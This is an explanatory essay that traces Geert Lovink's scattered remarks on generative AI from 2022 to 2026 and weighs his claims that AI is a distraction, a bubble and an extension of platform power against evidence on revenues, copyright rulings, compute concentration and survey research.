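# Geert Lovink's critique of generative AI, ChatGPT and AI hype

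## Who is Geert Lovink, and where has he written about AI?

Geert Lovink is a Dutch media theorist and internet critic. In 2004 he founded the Institute of Network Cultures (INC), a small research centre at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, and worked there until he retired in September 2026. He has written about the internet as a culture since the early 1990s, and since about 2011 he has mainly criticised social media and the companies behind them. Since late 2022 he has also commented on generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or code after training on large collections of existing material. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a generative AI system trained to predict text.

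Lovink's comments on AI are short, and nearly all of them appear in texts about other subjects. They rely heavily on an argument about the internet that he was making long before ChatGPT.

### From a squatters' weekly to a research institute

Lovink came to the internet through the Amsterdam squatters' movement. He and fellow activist Eveline Lubbers founded the squatters' weekly *bluf!*, and he wrote his master's thesis about it in 1983, as he told the media scholar Carlos Scolari in *Extinction Internet Interview with Geert Lovink* (2023). In 1987 he decided to become an independent media theorist, though he had no idea how to make it a profession. He was unemployed for nine years, helped run free radio stations and small publishing houses, and wrote with the theory collective Adilkno. He had no contact with academia for two decades.

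Lovink told the critic Ingrid Luquet-Gad in the interview *Geert Lovink* that he first tried computer networks in 1989, at a hackers' gathering in the Amsterdam music venue Paradiso, and got his own internet access in 1993. A year later he and Pit Schultz began a project of "internet criticism". The same circle started nettime, an international mailing list, in 1994–95, and it still runs. After the dotcom crash Lovink moved to Australia and took a doctorate, which he described to Scolari as "a necessary piece of paper" for starting the INC on his return. He deliberately placed the institute inside a vocational university so he wouldn't have to beg for academic credibility, and accepted that this meant no academic research grants or doctoral students. He didn't get a conventional chair until December 2021, when the University of Amsterdam, a separate institution, appointed him Professor of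 Art and Network Cultures, according to Eurozine's author page, *Geert Lovink*.

Lovink had to retire at 67, and his retirement also took the institute out of the university. In *exploring AI historiographies and chatbot materialities in Amsterdam* (2026), the researcher Jonathan Gray described visiting Lovink's office in the summer, before its books and papers went to archives and storage, and wrote that the INC would become autonomous on 1 September 2026. In *HvA Afscheidsinterview met Geert Lovink* (2026), an interview for the faculty newsletter, Joyce Wijhenke asked him whether the optimist or the pessimist had been proved right after twenty years. He answered that the pessimist had, because a handful of big companies had taken over the internet.

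### Net criticism, and how networks became platforms

Lovink uses "net criticism" to mean criticism of the internet as a culture, like the criticism others write about novels, films and plays. He told Gökhan Çolak in *Beyond the Platform* (2026) that Nettime's first purpose was to build a vocabulary for it. He does not think the attempt succeeded. He remarked to Luquet-Gad that France had an influential film magazine, *Cahiers du Cinéma*, but nobody ever founded a *Cahiers d'Internet*, and he attributed this to engineers and entrepreneurs having defined the medium from the start. He also told Çolak that one still cannot study internet culture. That is an overstatement, and two years earlier he had said more carefully that internet studies are academically "everywhere and nowhere".

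In the Luquet-Gad interview, Lovink sums up what he thinks went wrong: "media transmit, networks connect and platforms integrate". He associates media with the 1980s, networks with the 1990s and platforms with the 2010s, though he also treats them as layers that can coexist. A newspaper or broadcaster sends material to an audience. A network, such as a mailing list, links people who can all answer one another. A platform is a centrally owned online service, such as Instagram or Google, through which users, advertisers and suppliers must deal with one another. It combines the sending, the connecting and the underlying infrastructure in one set of apps.

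Lovink explained to Çolak how a service gets into that position. Venture capital pays for growth at any cost, which even a good website cannot match without such money. Once the service has a critical mass of users, its owner no longer has to deal with competitors and can invite everyone else in as suppliers, advertisers or users. Older networks then decline. As an example, Lovink told Scolari that Google treats the sender of an independent email list as a spammer if the list includes Gmail addresses. He was already calling the present "the age of network extinction" in August 2019, when he wrote the essay published as *Requiem for the Network* (2020).

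His two most recent books start from here. *Stuck on the Platform* (2022) is about a dependency on platforms that is as much mental as economic. In its conclusion, Lovink outlines how users might leave together, with alternatives for every layer of the technology, from infrastructure to apps. In *Platform Brutality* (2025) he goes further, arguing that social media used to only distract people but now wound them, partly because exclusion happens out of sight, in code and databases. He wants the platform principle itself dismantled and does not expect regulation to do it.

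AI enters this history late. Chatbots and algorithms aside, he told Çolak, it had no significant effect on internet culture until 2021–22.

### A dated guide to his remarks on AI

The first text usually cited is *Extinction Internet* (2022), Lovink's inaugural lecture at the University of Amsterdam, which he gave on 18 November 2022, twelve days before ChatGPT was released. The INC published it as a 74-page text, and on 14 December the magazine Eurozine published what *New Texts by Geert Lovink* (2022) calls "a shorter, edited version". The lecture is about the loss of any collective ability to imagine a different internet, and it mentions AI in passing. Lovink lists biased AI among the period's "techno-monstrosities", doubts that "ethical AI" will bring social justice, and names OpenAI's image generator Dall-E, between the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and Zoom, in a string of apps that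 come and go. He does not discuss ChatGPT, even in the Eurozine version, which appeared two weeks after its release. He and Alessandro Sbordoni don't mention it either in their conversation *The End of the Internet* (2023), published at the beginning of January.

Lovink first says something substantial about AI in the Scolari interview, which the two men conducted by email in July 2023 for the Spanish edition of *Extinction Internet*. Three of his seven answers touch on AI, and the last is entirely about it. It contains his description of AI as a distraction and his call for a "data strike", a collective refusal to supply the data the companies depend on. Lovink posted the text on his blog that November, so some readers date it four months too late.

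The Luquet-Gad interview took place at a Paris university in April 2024 and covers three decades of internet culture and art. In its one passage on AI, Lovink regrets that so many bright people have left the internet's unresolved problems for speculative debates about machine learning. The only other reference to AI is a brief mention alongside virtual reality and NFTs.

Lovink's book *Platform Brutality* came out in September 2025, nearly three years into the ChatGPT boom. Its thirteen chapters cover subjects including loneliness, smartphones, dreams and techno-feudalism (the thesis that platform owners now live off rents on access, as feudal lords did off rents on land). None has AI in its title. *Out Now* (2025), the Institute of Network Cultures' announcement of the book, listed "AI slop", meaning cheap machine-made content, as one of several features of online life. Enrico De Angelis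 interviewed Lovink about the book by email in November 2025, and Untold Magazine published the exchange on 20 January 2026 as *Interview with Geert Lovink about Platform Brutality* (2026). In it, Lovink gave generative AI half a sentence, saying that if you prompt it, "you will be offered the wrong information".

Lovink discussed AI more in 2026, though still in scattered remarks. The abstract for his April lecture in Zurich, *From Platform Brutality to Social Media Alternatives*, includes a line about users under Big Tech: "All they can do is swipe and prompt." He ended his June interview with Wijhenke by rejecting AI as a solution for education. His fullest treatment is in the Çolak interview, which he posted on 11 July. Asked in one of the ten questions to place generative AI in the history of the internet, he replies with two paragraphs on its late arrival, its costs, its centralisation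 and what he calls the AI bubble. AI also comes up in six of the other nine answers, on topics ranging from hate speech to the state of his own design school.

Lovink sent *Note to Self* (2026), a collage of more than twenty fragments, to nettime on 10 August. The second fragment opens with a paragraph of his own, in which he faults LLMs for leaving out the "techno-social", his word for social relations shaped by technology. Most of the other references to AI are reports and lines he collected from elsewhere.

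The last item is Lovink's farewell lecture, *In Defense of Media*, which he gave on 3 September 2026. Six days earlier, he had given a conference keynote with the same title, which the University of Amsterdam announced as *In Defense of Media* (2026). The Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences organised the farewell. In *Farewell lecture by Geert Lovink* (2026), it described the lecture's central question as whether social media are media at all, and did not mention AI. On his blog, Lovink (2026) introduced the lecture by discussing the stagnation of the platforms and the internet's military origins.

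Lovink published sixteen posts on that blog between late November 2025 and 9 October 2026, and two have AI in the title. In one, he interviews the designer Maisa Imamović about web design. The other, which Lovink (2026) posted in February, is a letter to him from Michael Mandiberg about Wikipedia and paid editors. Neither the book's contents nor these posts include an essay of his own on AI.

### AI work by others at his institute

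The INC has published a good deal on AI, and readers can easily credit Lovink with other people's arguments because he founded the institute and its themes overlap with his. The main example is *Vectoral Agents* (2025), a collection of five essays on power and what its editors, Jernej Markelj and Claudio Celis Bueno, call planetary computation. Rob Horning writes there about AI agents, Eryk Salvaggio contributes "The Domesday Generation", and the editors discuss how platforms feed user data into recommendation systems, search engines and language models. Lovink neither edited the collection nor contributed to it. The institute also published *Undead Digital Labor and the General Intellect*, Daniël de Zeeuw's conversation with Tiziana Terranova, which discusses how training data for tools like ChatGPT is taken from the public web. Terranova is a friend whose ideas Lovink often cites, but the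 conversation's analysis of AI and labour is hers and de Zeeuw's, and it is more developed than anything Lovink has written on the subject.

### What aphorisms and email interviews can support

Most of the texts in which Lovink discusses AI at any length are interviews, where someone else picks the subject. His silence on AI in January 2023 means little, since Sbordoni asked him about music, Mark Fisher and accelerationism but never about AI. In the final question of the 2023 interview, Scolari suggested that the debate on AI was displacing the one about platforms, and Lovink's reply included the words "I agree. AI is the perfect distraction." On its own, that could be politeness. But he had already called AI "a serious distraction" when answering a question about activist media that didn't mention AI, so the view can safely be attributed to him. He also raises AI unprompted in five answers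 in the Çolak interview. By mid-2026 AI had evidently become a regular part of his commentary, even if it was not a topic he set out to write about.

Lovink's slogans need careful reading because he often means something weaker or different from what they suggest. The University of Amsterdam's *The internet is headed for a point of no return* (2022) presented "Extinction Internet" as a forecast that the disadvantages of sharing opinions online would grow until people turned away from the internet. In the Eurozine text, however, Lovink explicitly declines to make the thesis depend on any sudden collapse, and says that the collective imagination is at stake. "I am not emotionally attached to any term," he told De Angelis, adding that he believes in the speculative potential of concepts to make a difference. A phrase like "data strike" is therefore a proposal to be tried out, and he has not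 specified who would strike or how.

*Note to Self* is the hardest to use because Lovink mixes attributed quotations with unattributed ones, headlines and lines he labels as slogans, without indicating which he endorses. For example, it would be unfair to cite "Google is training its AI on everything you type in Google Docs" as his own claim, since it appears in quotation marks, followed by the word "factoid".

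Lovink never defines "AI". In the Çolak interview he uses it for chatbots, LLMs, automated programming, summarising tools and the data-centre industry, and in *Note to Self* he treats machine learning and LLMs as one kind of software. Some of his complaints fit ChatGPT closely. Others, such as the one about toxic echo chambers, may be about how social media ranks posts at least as much as about text generation, but his wording is ambiguous.

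## Why does he call AI a distraction and a bubble?

Lovink calls AI a distraction because he thinks people who argue about it stop arguing about who owns the platforms. He calls it a bubble because nobody knows yet how the companies will earn back what they spend. He made the first argument between 2022 and 2024 and the second in 2026. Neither depends on the other, since a sound investment can still distract from more important things.

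### Distraction, 2022 to 2024

Lovink was making the distraction argument before he took an interest in AI. In the December 2022 version of *Extinction Internet*, he complained that "the focus has shifted into a parallel scene", meaning cryptocurrency and blockchain, while the techno-social remained neglected. He mentioned Dall-E only in a list of apps that "come and go", and he wanted people to build their own tools instead of asking what they could do with each new app. The list was partly right as a forecast, since Clubhouse and BeReal faded but TikTok and Zoom did not. Dall-E faded in name only, because OpenAI replaced it with a newer image generator inside ChatGPT in March 2025.

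By July 2023 AI had replaced crypto in Lovink's argument. He told Scolari that the big tech elite constantly needs to distract and confuse its users, and that the aim of AI is "to keep the attention away from the underlying platform question". He put the point to activists more practically, saying that many people feel time is running out, "so why waste our time on the 'AI question'?" He wanted activists to work out which forms of organisation could win on issues such as housing, climate and health.

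This mixes a claim about motive with a claim about effect. Lovink offers no evidence for the motive, and companies had obvious commercial reasons to build and sell chatbots. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, disputes a related argument, that talk of AI destroying humanity distracts from the harm AI does now. One of its objections also applies to Lovink's claim. A simpler explanation for the rise in investment and worry is that ChatGPT came out and people took an interest. They may be talking about AI for the same reason, without anyone having planned a distraction.

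There is better evidence for a weaker claim about motive, that people worked to win attention for chatbots. In *Ask Me Anything* (2026), Jascha Bareis used company websites, blog posts and interviews by prominent Silicon Valley figures, and New York Times articles to reconstruct how ChatGPT became an object of hype. Bareis found that privileged promoters and a media frenzy reinforced each other. This doesn't show that the promoters wanted to draw attention away from platform ownership.

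Lovink also weakens his own case in the Scolari interview. He concedes that distracting the public "increasingly" fails to work as planned. He then calls AI a parasitic technology, which companies train on texts and images that internet users never agreed to give them. If that is right, an argument about training data is also about who owns what on the internet, and people who spend time on the "AI question" may be working on the platform question after all.

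In April 2024 he reversed cause and effect. He told Luquet-Gad that so many bright minds had moved on to "metaphysical entities such as 'intelligence' and 'artificiality'" because the debate on how the internet should develop had died. This version is more plausible because it requires no plan by Big Tech, but it gives less reason to blame AI, since internet criticism would still be exhausted if people talked about AI less. One of the neglected problems he lists, deepfakes, is also a product of generative AI.

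### "Failed marketing", existential risk and the moratorium

In the 2023 interview, eight months after the release of ChatGPT, Lovink also spoke of "the failed marketing of AI". The context suggests he meant that the industry had trouble selling a bright future while its own engineers were warning the public about it. He had been describing a growing disbelief in technological fixes, and he went on to say that computer engineers had disagreed about AI's dark side from early on. He certainly knew that the product was spreading. In an undated conversation at a marketing conference in Istanbul, which Selin Ozkan published as *Q&A*, he spoke of "the enormous uptake of a company like OpenAI" in 2022.

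One of the engineers' warnings concerned existential risk, the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Lovink mentioned it only briefly, saying that AI eliminates jobs and "is supposedly also going to be an existential threat". With "supposedly" he distances himself somewhat from the idea, but he gives no argument against it and does not accuse the engineers of advertising. Three years later, when he told Çolak what he feared from the future, he named wars and "poly-crises". He seems unpersuaded by existential risk, or uninterested in it.

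Lovink complained to Scolari that journalists had immediately featured the engineers' internal debates and their manifestos for a moratorium on AI development. He named no manifesto, but the best known was the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He contrasted this coverage with the reception of his own circle's work on platform monopolies, delivery workers and content moderators, electricity use, mining in Congo, electronic waste and young people's mental health. He said the role of internet critics like himself had become "even more useless".

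This is a complaint about who counts as an expert, and it has some force, because a warning from inside an industry makes a better story than one from a critic who has been issuing warnings for decades. But the press did not simply adopt the engineers' view. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how people assess risk in public debate, discusses a *Nature* editorial that urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. A week later, the *Washington Post* ran a piece that dismissed existential risk as purely hypothetical. Lovink could answer that both pieces were still about AI, and that neither side of the debate addressed his subjects.

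### The dotcom comparison

The word "bubble" comes from the Çolak interview of July 2026. "No one knows what exactly will remain after the burst," Lovink said, and he compared AI with the dotcom mania, the boom in internet shares that began to collapse in March 2000. He remembers the aftermath well because he founded his institute during it. He told Wijhenke that companies went bankrupt, capital disappeared and expectations came to nothing.

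Lovink finds AI's business model unpredictable. He told Çolak that automation is more predictable, since companies are already eliminating middle-management jobs. Firms are still fighting over how to charge for AI, for instance by metering use in tokens, the fragments of text that an LLM reads and writes. He also considers the costs of building and running the machinery unknown.

Lovink made an earlier version of this argument in the Istanbul conversation. He told Ozkan that Silicon Valley still relies on the venture capital model of the 1990s, and so has to take a product from a few thousand early users to one or two billion very quickly. He called this need for rapid growth the companies' weak point. He said the model would fail if society frustrated them in that last phase, and he expected geopolitical conflict to contribute. ChatGPT still got a long way through that phase. In October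 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had 800 million weekly users.

In a different answer, Lovink extends the comparison to what followed the dotcom crash. He told Çolak that Web 2.0, the generation of websites that became social media, was built "on the remains of speculative dotcom-mania investments", including "dark fiber", optical cable that companies had laid during the boom and left unused. He dates the origins of Big Tech to this reconstruction period. In his account, then, the crash supplied cheap material for the next round of concentrated power. He does not apply this to AI, but the obvious inference is that a burst would ruin some investors and leave the survivors with cheap data centres. The parallel is imperfect, since optical cable stays useful for decades and AI chips age within a few years.

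Hype can mean overestimating what a technology can do, overestimating what it will earn, or giving it more attention than it deserves. Lovink's remarks touch on all three. The evidence for each differs greatly, so whether any of this amounts to hype depends on which kind is meant.

### What AI can do

Lovink often complains that companies present AI as a solution to every problem. He described this to Ozkan as "a solution in search of a problem", a phrase he credited to the technology critic Evgeny Morozov. He rarely says that AI cannot do something, though he complained to De Angelis about wrong answers and told Çolak that biases make AI summaries "boring and flat".

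If Lovink means that AI's abilities are mostly invented, a recent mathematical result challenges his view. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

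On capability, Lovink says in the Çolak interview that the issue in the current debate "is not software superiority but chips and scale". This may well describe what the companies compete over, but it doesn't describe what users get. A model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis is better software than one that can't, whether the improvement came from more chips or cleverer methods. The remark also fits awkwardly with talk of hype, because if scale produces these abilities, the money is buying real capability.

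Critics can drop the claim that AI doesn't work and keep their political point. In LSE's *Should you believe the AI hype?* (2026), Cristóbal Garibay-Petersen, Marta Lorimer and Bayar Menzat argue that public talk about AI has outrun its technical specifications and has left less room for democratic control. They made this argument in February, and the November proof undercuts its first half. The second half still holds, because people have at least as much reason to want a say over AI if it is powerful as if it is disappointing.

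### What AI earns

Lovink has a stronger case on returns. Demand from paying customers is substantial: Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Fortune (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. But the company made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit in the previous quarter, and its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on convertible notes. It had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, equal to some thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The payments will be spread over many years and revenue is still growing fast, so the company hasn't necessarily overreached, but its plans require a great deal more growth.

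Investors became nervous in the autumn. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, November 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., December 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). With the largest cloud companies on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, the Bank of England warned that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" (Reuters, November 2026, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). Opaque financing makes it more likely that trouble at one firm will spread to others.

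None of this is on the scale of the dotcom crash, when the Nasdaq lost more than three quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. Lovink's claim that "we're still in the AI bubble" therefore remains a forecast. His more modest statement, that nobody knows what will be left, is reasonable, but almost any outcome would be consistent with it.

### Where the attention goes

Public concern about platforms grew stronger as talk of AI grew, which counts against Lovink's claim that AI distracts people from them. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, a law aimed at the power of the largest platforms. Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on major social media services since 10 December 2025. Lovink told Wijhenke that it was only in 2025–26 that more people realised social media no longer worked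 as they used to. In October 2026 he wrote on his blog that concerns about social media had "turned mainstream".

He could reply that this is the wrong kind of attention. He told Çolak that policy is mainly "focused on policing teenagers—not on regulating platforms". That is only partly fair to the Australian law, which places the duty and the fines on the companies and does not penalise children. But such a law does not change ownership, which is what he says AI conceals. A bigger problem for his distraction thesis is that in 2026, in the interview and the October post, he blames the diversion not on AI but on doctors and psychologists who treat social media use as an illness.

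The best evidence for his thesis is the US antitrust case against Google. In August 2024 federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The government asked the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser. In September 2025 Mehta refused, and wrote that the emergence of generative AI had changed the course of the case, because chatbots now offered Google some competition. AI did weaken the attempt to change who owns Chrome, but it did so by competing with Google rather than by distracting the court, which was directly examining Google's power as a platform.

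Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested a related claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, who came from the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a Zurich research programme on digitalisation. They preregistered the experiments, fixing their plans before collecting data. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. They were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about it without lowering concern about immediate harms.

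This counts against a popular argument, but not against Lovink's. Hoes and Gilardi asked whether one worry about AI pushes out another, not whether AI as a whole pushes out the question of who owns the platforms, which is Lovink's claim. Their experiments also measured what individuals said after reading headlines. A person can easily worry about two things at once, but parliaments have limited time and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise chatbots, similarly cautions that the result weighs against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

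In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and advises readers to assume in general that such claims of distraction are false. The experiments don't support such a broad assumption, but they do give Lovink's readers a reason to ask for evidence of displacement, which he has not supplied.

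### Two objections to talk of hype

Some critics on the left think that exposing hype is the wrong priority. In *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* (2025), Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer define AI hype as a promise that a tool can do something it can't. They agree that such promises are everywhere and that people should correct them. But they argue that an employer can cut wages just by threatening to replace workers, even if the machine can't match them. A worse product at a much lower price can also take over a market, as fast fashion did. The sales pitch is meant for investors and corporate customers, and workers hear it as a threat. Blix and Glimmer conclude that ending the exaggeration would solve hardly any of these problems.

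Blix and Glimmer do not mention Lovink, and much of their argument does not apply to him, since he too cares more about power than about inflated product claims. It does apply to his use of the word "bubble", which is chiefly a warning to people with money at stake. A crash would not restore the jobs that employers had already cut or made worse. Their argument applies even more to his question "why waste our time on the 'AI question'?", because a translator whose client has just halved the fee cannot skip that question the way an activist can.

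Kazys Varnelis, a historian of architecture and network culture, objects from the opposite direction. In his essay *2025-in-review*, he grants that the early dismissals were not unreasonable. People tried the first tools, encountered invented facts, read about slop and environmental ruin, and concluded that AI was not worth their attention. In 2025 OpenAI's updates disappointed and Wall Street began to talk of a bubble. But Varnelis argues that people who judged AI by its failures missed its "breakneck progress" that year, above all in agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks and write and run code.

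Varnelis is an enthusiast who uses AI in his art and research. His example of a dismissive critic is the science fiction writer Bruce Sterling, and nothing suggests he had Lovink in mind. His objection fits Lovink in 2022, when he grouped Dall-E with passing apps. It fits Lovink's later criticism less well, because Lovink never based his case on having tried a chatbot and found it useless. He thought people should be discussing something else, and that criticism doesn't depend on how good the models are.

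### Did he change his mind by 2026?

Lovink has not withdrawn any of his 2023 statements, but his argument has changed somewhat. He does not use the word "distraction" in his answers to Çolak. There he treats AI as a force with its own effects, which has set off the decline of Google's search engine, spread into software production and put managers out of work. He also recommends "cultivating cultural disdain towards platforms and AI", which makes AI a target alongside the platforms, whereas in 2023 he treated it mainly as something that hid them.

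Lovink's view of AI's finances changed more. He told Scolari that the business of training AI on other people's data "will be a lucrative one", at least until users organised a data strike. By 2026 he saw the business model as the great unknown. Anthropic's accounts support his earlier view on revenue and his later view on profit.

His priorities changed less. When Çolak asked him for the most urgent question in media, he answered "the Media Question itself" and said that AI provides no answer to how people will sort out their communication and conflicts.

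## How does he connect AI with the power of the platforms?

Lovink thinks AI adds to the power of the platforms because it uses what people put online and needs computers that only a few firms can afford. He has never set this out as a single argument. He makes the point about data in the 2023 Scolari interview and the points about computers and pricing in the 2026 Çolak interview.

### From feeds and search to LLMs

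Lovink told Çolak that AI, apart from "chatbots and algorithms", reached internet culture so late because it had split from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, in 1955. In his account, LLMs then became possible only once companies had data centres, huge collections of data and Nvidia's chips working together.

"Algorithms" is a big exception. By the mid-2010s Google was using machine learning to help rank search results, and YouTube was using it to choose recommendations, so AI was already shaping what people saw online. The case for continuity is therefore stronger than Lovink makes it. The platforms had the data, engineers and machines because they had spent years ranking posts and selling ads. His history also leaves out the role of ideas, such as the transformer, the design behind most LLMs, which Google researchers published in 2017. Chips and data alone would not have produced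 ChatGPT.

Lovink also called AI parasitic because of its training data. He told Çolak that the costs of building and running AI plants, including scarce electricity and water, were "astronomical". In his view, there are therefore few players, all looking for ways to meter access, and the industry stands for centralisation and political control in both China and the United States.

Lovink gives no figures for energy use. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and expected their consumption to roughly double by 2030. That share is modest globally, but a data centre can account for a very large share of the electricity used in a nearby town. In 2022 Lovink told the University of Amsterdam that the rejection of Meta's plan for a big data centre at Zeewolde seemed to be a turning point for a country in the grip of large corporations.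 It may have been a turning point locally, but companies have since built much larger data centres elsewhere.

### Is AI a parasite?

A parasite lives off its host and harms it. Wikipedia is a good test. Lovink mentioned it to Scolari when he asked who had consented to training. Its licence lets anyone reuse the articles if they give credit and share adaptations on the same terms. Editors therefore consented to reuse, but hardly any of them can have had chatbots in mind, and chatbots often give no credit.

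There are signs that AI is harming Wikipedia. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported in April 2025 that bots caused 65% of its most expensive traffic. That October it said human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year, partly because search engines answer questions directly. Fewer readers probably means fewer future editors and donors. But the relationship is no longer entirely one-sided, since in January 2026 the foundation named Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that pay for its data service.

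Courts have given less support to Lovink's stronger word, "theft". In June 2025 the American judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books, but not build a permanent library of pirated copies. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books. Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge, Vince Chhabria, found for Meta in a similar case because the plaintiffs' evidence was weak, but wrote that training without permission would often be illegal. European courts disagreed too. In November 2025 London's High Court decided that an image model was not itself an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics.

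These cases mostly protect authors, publishers and photo agencies. People who post on platforms have usually already given the owner a broad licence, and Lovink's link between AI and platforms is strongest here. Reddit has sold Google access to its users' posts since 2024, and the users get nothing. In May 2025 Meta began training on the public posts of adults in the European Union, after a Cologne court refused to stop it. People could object, but only if they knew about it and filled in a form. Meta already has these posts, while an outside developer would have to scrape or buy them.

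### Who owns the machines?

Data on computing power support Lovink's claim of centralisation. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues (2025) compiled data on about 500 AI supercomputers and found that companies' share of the computing power had risen from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The United States had about 75% of the total and China 15%. The data cover only a minority of the world's capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain.

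China fits his account less well. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. Chinese companies have also released the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A university or firm with suitable hardware can run such a model without paying by the token or sending its data to the developer, and the developer can't cut off its access. The best of these models are some months behind the leading closed ones, a small gap for most purposes.

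Open-weight models are the main problem for Lovink's picture of metered access, and he does not discuss them with Çolak. They don't refute it, because they spread control over use much more than control over development, and someone still has to train the next model. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) reported that Moonshot, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

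Some of the leading AI developers are newer companies than the platform owners. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Both have relied on money and computing from Microsoft, Amazon or Google, so the platforms have kept some power over their new competitors. Still, it would be too simple to describe the AI industry as the same few firms.

### Techno-feudalism, or "swipe and prompt"

Lovink increasingly describes this dependence as techno-feudalism. His fullest text on the subject, *Cloud Capital and Platform Regression* (Institute of Network Cultures, 2024), reviews a book by the Greek economist Yanis Varoufakis. Varoufakis argues that owners of "cloud capital" charge other businesses rent for access to customers, while users work unpaid for these owners by supplying data. The political theorist Jodi Dean, in *The Neofeudalising Tendency of Communicative Capitalism*, likewise compares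 platform owners to lords because they own the tools and market access that everyone else needs.

Lovink uses Adobe as an example. Designers used to buy its software once and work offline for as long as they liked, and now they subscribe. He does not extend the example to AI, but metered access to a chatbot works in much the same way, since a customer who stops paying loses the tool.

In 2024 Lovink still had doubts about the term "techno-feudalism". He said the materialist in him would rather study the chip firms ASML, Nvidia and TSMC than "this metaphysical entity of 'the cloud'". He also noted that feudal lords took goods under threat of violence, whereas extraction under capitalism is economic, and he wondered why critics shouldn't stick with "platform capitalism". By April 2026 the abstract of his Zurich lecture, the source of "swipe and prompt", described Big Tech as aiming to establish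 a techno-feudalist economy with "enslaved users". Yet he had insisted in an essay on data (Institute of Network Cultures, 2022) that "users are not slaves". Abstracts are written to attract an audience, and the one for a June talk, the Neocypherpunk Summit's *From Platform Brutality to Streaming Alternatives* (2026), refers only to "passive usership" and promises ways out of it.

The critic Evgeny Morozov, in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, asks whether firms like Google and Amazon are really rentiers or just capitalists. In AI they look like capitalists, because they invest enormous sums in machinery and undercut one another. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A rentier whose customers couldn't leave would have no reason to cut prices that much. The feudal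 comparison works better for AI developers that rent their computing from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and Varoufakis might call these developers vassals.

"Swipe and prompt" also treats two different activities as one. Swiping only lets users choose from what a feed offers, whereas they can prompt a model for a working program, perhaps one that replaces a subscription. Prompting therefore lets them do more, but the model's owner still controls what it costs and which requests it refuses.

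### From a profile to exclusion

Lovink thinks the harm goes beyond rent. In November 2025 he described to De Angelis a "sliding scale of violence" that begins when someone creates a profile. People are then sorted by identity, nationality, race, face or genes, and groups are selected and isolated. At the far end is expulsion or even extermination. Most people on the scale notice little more than that they don't get the loan, the visa or the job, and they can't find out why.

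His example was a report by the news site 404 Media that Google hosted an app that let local police identify immigrants by their faces, while it removed apps that warned people about immigration agents. Lovink opened his farewell lecture in September 2026 with the same theme, saying that tech owners who side with Trump and the immigration agency ICE had pushed "innocent data extractivism" aside. His fear of registers comes from his family. He told De Angelis that his mother smuggled resistance newspapers as a teenager in Nazi-occupied Breda, and that he was brought up to fight identity cards and central databases.

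A more recent Dutch case falls in the middle of this scale. The Dutch tax authority used a risk model that counted foreign nationality against people who claimed childcare benefits. It wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. But this was a state using its own records, and the model was not generative AI. The case shows that profiling can ruin people who never learn how officials selected them, but not that a social media profile tends to lead anywhere near the far end of the scale. Lovink lists the steps without saying how often one leads to the next. Generative AI has only a small part in his list, as a source of wrong answers.

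### Why he rejected "ethical AI"

In *Extinction Internet*, Lovink dismissed "ethical AI" and added that neither it nor "good data" would end racial capitalism or forestall climate disaster. He gave his reasons in the essay on data from April 2022. "There is no data ethics inside a wrong system," he wrote there, adapting a line by the philosopher Theodor Adorno. He found American studies of racist algorithms convincing but thought they did not go far enough, because making a ranking fairer leaves the ranking in place. He also thought that ethics commissions only prolong the system. He therefore called on governments to defund data science and AI research, including its "ethics washing", and for an end to "constructive collaborations".

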